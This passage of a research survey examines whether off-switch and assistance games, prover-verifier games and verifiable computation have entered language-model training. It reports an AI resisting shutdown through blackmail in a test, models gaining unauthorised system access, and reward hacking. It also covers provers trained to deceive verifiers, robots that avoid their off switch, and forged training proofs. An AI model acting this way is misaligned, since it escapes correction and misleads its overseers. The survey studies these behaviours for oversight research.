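which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. The threshold is no accident. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so the robot defers only if e is below 1 − p. In other words, the person has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

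Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A robot that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational person. They considered it reasonable for a robot not to defer in some cases, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied several kinds of bounded rationality and again found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

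A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Such a robot would accept correction but would be bad at choosing useful actions to propose, and in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations this drawback grew with the number of actions available.

### Uncertainty about the wrong things

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that these results assume the robot's model has no serious errors, although an off switch is mainly for cases where something has gone wrong. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

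A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ. If θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5. The remaining cases can't make up for that, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot is certain of the formula that contains θ. The person's order to shut down may change the robot's belief about θ, but the robot still calculates that continuing is better for either value.

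Carey found that a robot hard-coded to obey the switch could achieve an expected value of 0.9. Even hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. He tried to fix that by rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then it either shut down when nothing was wrong or still avoided the switch whenever avoiding it brought a small benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and Russell had anticipated part of this problem. The off-switch paper lists misspecified models as future work, and in 2017 they, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a remedy. The robot follows orders for a trial period, then checks whether its model predicted them accurately, and if it didn't, the robot obeys from then on. Carey replied that some errors would pass this check. If the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it can predict every order and still choose the bad one later.

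Inverse reward design, another proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, allows for mistakes in the reward that a designer writes. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the robot infers the true reward from the written one, the task the designer had in mind, and a set of possible rewards. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt could earn more by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. If the designer was thinking of ordinary dirty rooms, rewarding cleaning and rewarding a clean floor would have produced much the same behaviour. Both remain plausible as the true reward, so the robot has a reason to be careful when they conflict. The survey reports that the method reduced undesirable behaviour in experiments. But the method can't recover a true reward that is missing from the set, so Carey's objection applies here too.

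The objection about vanishing uncertainty depends on the same issue. As the robot learns more, it has less reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that a robot that knows what the person wants should prevent the person's mistakes. They are right if the robot's beliefs are correct, but a robot with a bad model can become just as confident. To prevent this, designers would have to include every important possibility in the robot's initial beliefs, which Carey considers unrealistic because reasoning over all possible values is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it could be compatible with CIRL.

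### People who can't see everything

The off-switch result also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and gives the person and the AI separate, incomplete observations. Suppose the AI sees a test result proving that an action is beneficial. The person can't see the result, and a usually reliable alarm has just gone off, so they would rationally press the switch. An AI that shares their goals then does better by acting without asking.

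This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, where the AI may know much more than its supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related problem, that if the robot has other ways to learn about U, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extended the off-switch game to repeated decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Training changes only the layer that decides when to ask, not the existing model that proposes the actions.

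Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the person doesn't lose. It requires the game to have a shared potential Φ. The agent's value is Φ plus a term that the agent can't affect, so any gain from changing its own policy has to come from a rise in Φ. The person's value is also Φ plus another term, but the agent can affect that one. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, based on the idea that asking carries a penalty. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, so a designer who gets the penalties wrong loses the guarantee.

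They tested the approach on a grid where the original model's route crossed lava. The simulated person knew nothing about the goal and could only choose safe moves at random, but the agent learned to ask near the lava and reached its goal without entering it. In their main test, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the roles of agent and overseer on tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations. No person took part, so the test doesn't show whether real overseers would behave as the game requires.

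### How RLHF differs

Researchers now often call CIRL and its variants assistance games. RLHF lacks the features that produce the results above, though it can look like a simple assistance game.

| | Assistance game | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Acts alongside the machine and may teach or correct it | Compares finished outputs |
| What the machine learns | A probability for each possible reward, updated as the person acts | One score for each output |
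| What it maximises | The person's true reward, which it never fully knows | The learned score, minus a penalty for drifting |
| How far it plans | Over both players' future actions | Usually one response |
| Why it would ask a question | The answer could improve what it does next | Raters liked answers that asked |

A developer can update the reward model during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) retrained theirs 19 times in some runs as new comparisons came in. But between updates, training optimizes the language model for the reward model's score as if it were the true reward. The drift penalty partly substitutes for uncertainty about the reward, but it gives the language model no incentive to consult anyone.

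Ignoring uncertainty is sometimes correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot can learn nothing more about θ, it should maximise the average reward under its current belief. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues similarly trained several reward models and averaged them, using the disagreement between the models only to choose which video clips to show people next. In the off-switch example, acting has an average value of 2, so the robot acts. That is the right choice if nobody is available to ask, but a chat assistant can usually ask its user.

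Both approaches also use a similar formula for how people choose between options. This is weak evidence of a connection, because Christiano and colleagues took theirs from Bradley and Terry (1952) and later choice theory.

### What the RLHF papers cite

Christiano and colleagues knew about CIRL and wrote that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of it, one in which the person can only state preferences. But they credited the basic approach to Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) and their way of collecting comparisons to Wilson and colleagues (2012), all of which predates CIRL. They didn't attribute any part of their algorithm to CIRL, although the idea could easily have reached OpenAI through Pieter Abbeel, one of CIRL's inventors, who had an affiliation there in 2016.

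The citation to CIRL had disappeared by the time RLHF reached language models. Ziegler and colleagues don't cite CIRL, although they cite debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as reasons to study human feedback in natural language. They took their method from Christiano and colleagues and added the drift penalty, which they credited to Natasha Jaques and others.

Later papers, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), kept the same basic design. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, credits RLHF to Christiano and colleagues and to the summarisation work. None of these methods has the model track a hidden θ or plan around what the person will do next.

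### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a few possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, tried a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. A person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

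PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed because the assistant had to learn to guess the plan and act on its guesses at the same time. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The assistant can therefore act on what it has learned so far and wait where it is still unsure.

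Training also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight ways of modelling them. The models that assumed near-optimal behaviour predicted poorly. One of them finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these models performed worst, which supports the objection that a wrong model of the person makes the assistant worse. Models that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning gave the best results.

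They then compared the assistant with two others that imitated standard language-model training. One learned to predict what a person would do next, like a code-completion tool, and the other also received supervised fine-tuning on the actions of an expert human helper. These are the averages with a simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
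|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses with different helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

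The experiment shows that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of goals, but it doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF comparison because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The fine-tuned assistant also learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, whereas AssistanceZero trained in simulation with rewards based on the true plans.

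Laidlaw and colleagues outline how a developer could use the same method for language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would earn no reward for deceiving the user, though it could still earn reward by deceiving the judge. In Minecraft, the reward comes from comparing blocks with a known plan, but most requests to a chatbot can't be checked that way. For code, the researchers suggest tests hidden from the user, which would turn the assistance game into a form of RLVR.

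*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method that trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program, leaving the important decisions to the person. The method does not infer the person's goal.

### Newer theory and the grade of influence

Two papers from July 2026 make assistance games easier to solve, under strict conditions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which the person can reveal any goal with a single action, without losing anything by it. For example, suppose two blocks are stacked. Plan A puts two more on the side, and plan B puts one on the side and one on top. The person wants plan A, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

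The person places a block on the side. A robot that reads this as ordinary building assumes that someone with plan A would always do this and someone with plan B would do it half the time. The probability it gives A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes B, which is wrong if the person wanted A. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot is certain of B and puts the last block on the side, which also completes B. A robot that expects the person to communicate does better. It takes a block on the side to mean A, because someone who wanted B would have started with the top to avoid confusion.

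*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the remaining shortfall from the 63% level tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players share a code beforehand. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to observe the true reward after every round, and neither condition holds for a deployed chatbot.

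For preference training, the evidence supports only the first grade of influence, a citation. AssistanceZero reaches the second, a research experiment, but with a small network in Minecraft. Overman and Bayati's test of a descendant of the off-switch game also reaches the second grade, and it used language models. There is no documented case of a developer using an assistance game to train a released model. A model that accepts correction isn't evidence that its developer used one, because developers can train for that directly, without giving the model a hidden reward to learn about. Anthropic tries to do this with Claude's constitution. Much better evidence would be a training run in which the assistant had to work out a simulated user's hidden goal and was rewarded according to that goal instead of ratings.

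## Have interactive proofs and verifiable computation entered training?

An assistance game assumes that the machine and the person share an objective. Interactive proofs instead assume that a powerful prover may do anything to get its claim accepted, and they let a much weaker verifier check whether the claim is true.

Suppose Vera is colour-blind and has two scarves that look identical to her, and Paul claims that one is red and the other green. Vera holds the scarves behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to Paul again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, Paul can always tell, so the test has completeness, meaning that a true claim always passes. If the colours are the same, Paul can only guess, and the probability that he answers correctly in all ten of ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The test therefore has soundness, meaning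 that a false claim fails, up to a small probability of error. Vera can test the claim without seeing the colours because Paul doesn't know how the coin landed.

Completeness requires only that some honest prover can convince the verifier, so a developer can test it by trying a good model. Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, so experiments can refute it but cannot establish it.

Researchers have brought these ideas into machine learning in several ways. Some train models to give answers that a weaker verifier can check. Others use an exact checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, as the source of reward. Still others try to prove facts about the training run itself.

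### Training a model to be checkable

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks as both prover and verifier. The verifier was rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover was rewarded whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the correct answer was no. In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

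Their theorems show that the order of play matters. If the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to the prover's strategy, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If both commit at the same time, the game also has an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can start a useful protocol alone.

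At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried the verifier-first version on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Both players came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trained under two prompts. It was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when prompted to be "helpful", and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier when prompted to be "sneaky". The next verifier also trained on those deceptive solutions, so the same tricks no longer fooled it.

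OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round set up the right multiplication, 5 × 9, but gave the answer as 36. One from the third round did the arithmetic correctly but turned the words into the wrong equations, making Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 15 × 5 = 75.

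Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. After several rounds of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as when it trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

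People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. In proof terms, completeness improved for the human judges, but soundness declined. This finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, and a developer would deploy only the helpful prover. It is still a reason not to treat a small model's growing resistance to deception as evidence that people would also become harder to deceive.

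The verifier's resistance was limited and depended on its size relative to the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers. From the second round on, none of these provers fooled a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps, but verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable for several more rounds. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Verifiers a ten-thousandth of the prover's size were too weak, and training became unstable.

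#### The reward that worked didn't fit the theorem

Kirchner and colleagues proved a version of the 2021 result for their own game. They acknowledge that the proof assumes the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, which a language model isn't, and that training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

A more revealing mismatch is that the reward that worked best broke a condition of the theorem. The theorem requires any solution that matches the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) to earn more than any solution that doesn't. The researchers tried a reward with this property, but training went badly. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. The reward that worked best gave a fixed penalty to every solution with a below-average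 verifier score, even a correct one from the helpful prover. The tuning may have favoured one reward over the other, but here the researchers got the idea for the game from the theory and chose the details by experiment.

The study is a research experiment, the second grade of influence, and its link to the theory is unusually explicit. OpenAI has not documented using the game to train a released model. By the time the paper appeared, three of its six authors had left OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had earlier proposed recursive reward modelling. The method also needs known answers to train both players, and the tasks that most need oversight don't have them.

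Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct. Reasoning models now do something similar when they think at length and then write a shorter answer, but nothing shows that this came from the paper. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, an outside article from Weights & Biases, *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight?*, speculated that prover-verifier games were at the model's core.

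### Proving one answer at a time

A trained verifier can be fooled in ways nobody has discovered yet. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training only the prover. The verifier is written by hand and proven sound before training starts.

Their test case was the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model states that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, it adds the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

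(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The verifier doesn't have to search for the answer or trust the model.

A model that is 99% accurate on average may be wrong on the question a user asks. With a self-proving model, training affects only how often the model produces an acceptable proof. Amit and colleagues say it does so with high probability over random inputs, while the verifier's soundness holds for every input. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute divisors and prove them correct. Its best version succeeded 96% of the time, according to the summary site Paper Notes. In the remaining cases, the user would have no proof, but a wrong answer wouldn't be accepted.

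The method only works for tasks that have a proof system. One exists for divisors, but not for judging whether a summary is fair. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that related work of this kind relies on hand-crafted verifiers, and trains the verifier instead. That extends the method to tasks such as checking code, but soundness must then be measured again rather than proved.

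### When a person is the verifier

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes. It studies a person questioning a finished model about its answer, so it concerns how models are used more than how they are trained, but it shows what a guarantee about a human verifier would require.

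In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. This breaks down into J requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the records. If there is a conflict, each check finds it with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes it with probability at most

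1 − c/J.

Each passed check multiplies a running score by the inverse of this number. The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers and even if the organiser's errors are related to what happened earlier.

With 20 requirements, a 1% error rate in checking and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 60 passed checks. Even if the model always supplies the right records, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true schedule is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be less work and better on both counts, with at least a 99% chance of catching a conflict and an 82% chance of accepting a true schedule.

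Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to expose any error. To test a claimed product of two large matrices, a verifier can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so the chance that five independent tests all miss it is at most 1 in 32. Zhang and colleagues use this as an example where a person could meet the targets through small checks but not by multiplying the matrices directly, although they had to assume how mentally demanding each task is.

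For most claims a language model makes, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose a falsehood. Zhang and colleagues treat these probabilities as inputs to be supplied for each application. People may also be unable to check claims reliably on demand. In experiments from 2020 that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used a second language model in place of the person, and whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the pair of models.

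### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

Press reports in August 2025 suggested that OpenAI had begun using something like a verifier in training. The Information published the original article, "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon", by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew, on 4 August. A language model reportedly checked and graded another model's answers, using various sources to research them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, the verifier could even rate creative writing, and OpenAI used it for the experimental model that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

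OpenAI's researchers confirmed part of this. In a thread quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Noam Brown wrote that the company had "developed new techniques that make LLMs a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks". The olympiad team used general-purpose reinforcement learning instead of formal verification tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown didn't share the technical details or describe a verifier.

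If the reports are accurate, OpenAI rewarded a model using another model's grades on tasks without a simple answer key. That is RLAIF, possibly with a much better grader than usual. The reports don't show that the grader was sound or that it had anything to do with interactive proofs.

The connections people have drawn in public between the universal verifier and prover-verifier games are guesses. A forum user writing as proverestimator, for example, asked whether the universal verifier might resemble prover-estimator debate and noted its similarity to OpenAI's earlier games. OpenAI had published that work a year earlier, and the names are similar, but the reported method lacks the features that would point to those games. In the 2024 experiment, the verifier was far weaker than the prover, trained against a "sneaky" prover rewarded for deceiving it, and needed known answers. The reports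 describe a grader with extra resources, used for tasks where answers are hard to check, and mention no sneaky prover. A developer who wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code could have arrived at such a grader without the theory of interactive proofs.

### Automatic checks as reward

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train reasoning models. Some of its automatic checks are formally sound, but others only resemble proofs.

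| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not say what the person meant |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on every other input |
| Answer matching | The final answer agrees with the stored one | The reasoning, or the stored answer |
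| Language-model grader | The grader approved | Anything the grader missed |

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, in which people write mathematics in a formal language. Its kernel is a small core that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The rest of the system can be complicated and unreliable, because every proof has to pass the kernel. If the kernel has no bugs and the proof adds no axioms of its own, an accepted proof is correct, whether it came from a mathematician or from a model that had learned to cheat.

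Unit tests offer no such protection. Suppose a developer tests a leap-year function on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900. Reinforcement learning would reward it as much as a correct function. Answer matching can accept flawed reasoning that ends at the right number and reject a right answer phrased in an unexpected way. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues describe how rule-based matching struggles with model responses, which are often long, varied and nuanced.

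Automatic judges can make frequent errors when the task is to use a computer. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* summarises work at Microsoft, separate from OpenAI's reported system, on judging whether an agent completed its task. Two earlier judges had false-positive rates above 45% and 22%. An agent trained against the worse one could be rewarded for nearly half of its failures. Microsoft's verifier reduced the rate to almost zero, but that rate was measured on existing attempts, so it doesn't show how often the verifier would wrongly pass an agent trained to satisfy it.

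#### AlphaProof and DeepSeekMath-V2

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with a sound check. A language model translated mathematics problems written in ordinary language into millions of formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, and learned from the attempts that Lean's proof checker accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached a silver-medal score.

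Many of the automatic translations were probably wrong, but this mattered little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement and proving it is good practice. At the competition, people translated the problems by hand, because a proof of the wrong statement would have been useless.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without a proof assistant. A verifier, which is a language model trained on proofs graded by experts, gives each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek found that a verifier rewarded only for predicting the right score could invent flaws to justify it, so the company trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. It also rewarded the prover for assessing its own proofs honestly as well as for writing good ones. The model reached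 gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for university students.

This is the closest a documented, released model comes to the prover-verifier idea. It has a prover and a trained verifier that improves as the prover produces harder cases. But it has no sneaky prover, and the verifier isn't a weak stand-in for a person. DeepSeek also didn't prove that the verifier was sound, and a formal kernel can't check proofs written in ordinary language. DeepSeek's stated reasons for the design concern mathematics, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning and many theorems have no final answer to match. On this evidence, the method resembles oversight theory but didn't come from it.

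The history of RLVR in general supports the same conclusion. Proof assistants with small trusted kernels go back to the 1970s, and programmers have long used tests to check whether code works. In 2018, the year of the debate and amplification proposals, Cezary Kaliszyk and colleagues were already using reinforcement learning to guide a theorem prover. Researchers in that field had a sound checker and needed a way to search for proofs, so they didn't need a theory of supervision to see that the checker could supply a reward.

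#### Did the statement say what was meant?

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement captures the original question. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone formalises it and forgets the word "positive", a model can refute it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would correctly accept this refutation, but nobody would have learned anything about Fermat's theorem. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about systems that turn informal proofs into formal ones.

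In software, a gap like this could become a target for reward hacking. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a sorting function along with a proof that its output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, which is easy to state. For a web browser, the full specification could be nearly as hard to get right as the program, and someone would have to check it. A sound checker therefore moves part of the oversight problem from the proof to the statement. This is often a large improvement, because a statement can be far shorter than its proof, but the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of what to prove, which a person or a model still has to make.

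### Proofs about the training run

Cryptographers would instead use proofs to let a developer show that it trained a model in a particular way, for example on a declared dataset or with less than a certain amount of computation.

The simplest way to verify training is to repeat some of it. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. The verifier has to accept small differences because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Other researchers, and later some of the original team, found ways to exploit this tolerance and forge records that would pass even though the claimed training was never done.

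According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), zero-knowledge proofs are complete and sound, and they also reveal nothing to the verifier about the prover's secret. For training, the secret would be the weights and the data, so the developer could prove to a regulator that it had followed the declared procedure without handing over either.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, produces proofs of training for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking the finished proof takes about 130 milliseconds, however long the training was. Producing it takes about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images, which a graphics processor would normally complete in well under a second. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Proving time depends heavily on the network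 and on what the proof covers. In 2023 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size. Faster methods may have appeared since, but they would have to handle much larger models to be used at the frontier. DeepSeek's V3, a language model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 67,000 times as many as the networks in these two studies.

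Proving that a finished model produced a given output is easier. In 2024 Sun and colleagues reported proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, with each proof taking up to 15 minutes. Such a proof would help a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but it doesn't show whether the output is true.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring compute was designed for training runs so large that proving every step is impractical. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to explain those fingerprints to inspectors, who could repeat parts of the run. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

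Inspecting a sample of chips takes much less work than watching every chip. If a forbidden training run occupies 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspectors still have to determine whether the developer's account of a fingerprint is true, and for that the proposal depends on the same kind of check that researchers fooled in proof-of-learning.

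None of these methods supplies a reward or changes what a model learns. A proof of training could establish that a developer ran RLHF exactly as declared, but the declared reward model could still score long answers above correct ones. Such proofs could instead improve the evidence about developers' methods. A company that said it had trained a model with debate could prove this to outsiders without publishing the model.

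## What do developers' own documents say about how released models are trained?

Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a frontier model, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers usually release a system card (or model card) with each model, describing the model's abilities, test results and risks. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that a model is safe enough to use, and statements of how they want their models to behave. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, often add technical reports that explain the rewards used in training in much more detail.

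### About a page on training

System cards are long, but very little of them concerns training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training and more than 25 on the risk of people losing control of the model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers the training data, the training process and the company's crowd workers on one page. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has nearly the same passage about reinforcement learning that the company used for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, the blogger Mowshowitz titles the section on training "The Usual Model Training Summary".

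Developers publish even less about some models. In 2025 Fortune reported that experts had said the model cards for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 gave too little detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

If a one-page summary doesn't mention debate or a theorem, that is weak evidence that the developer used neither. Risk reports are better evidence, because a developer who believed that its training came with a guarantee would have good reason to cite it there. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot risk report that its model was weak at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. It based the second claim on an audit of the model's behaviour, monitoring, and evidence about reward hacking and training methods. These are all observations, and later observations can overturn the conclusions drawn from them. In 2026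 Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### The methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google name

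Anthropic's shorter documents mostly state what was used in training and what the training aimed for. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data used in reinforcement learning. On its transparency pages, Anthropic writes that post-training of Claude Opus 4.7 aimed for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is much more informative. The work it describes began after Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that its alignment training for the Claude 4 models had left a gap. The vast majority of that training was RLHF on ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task.

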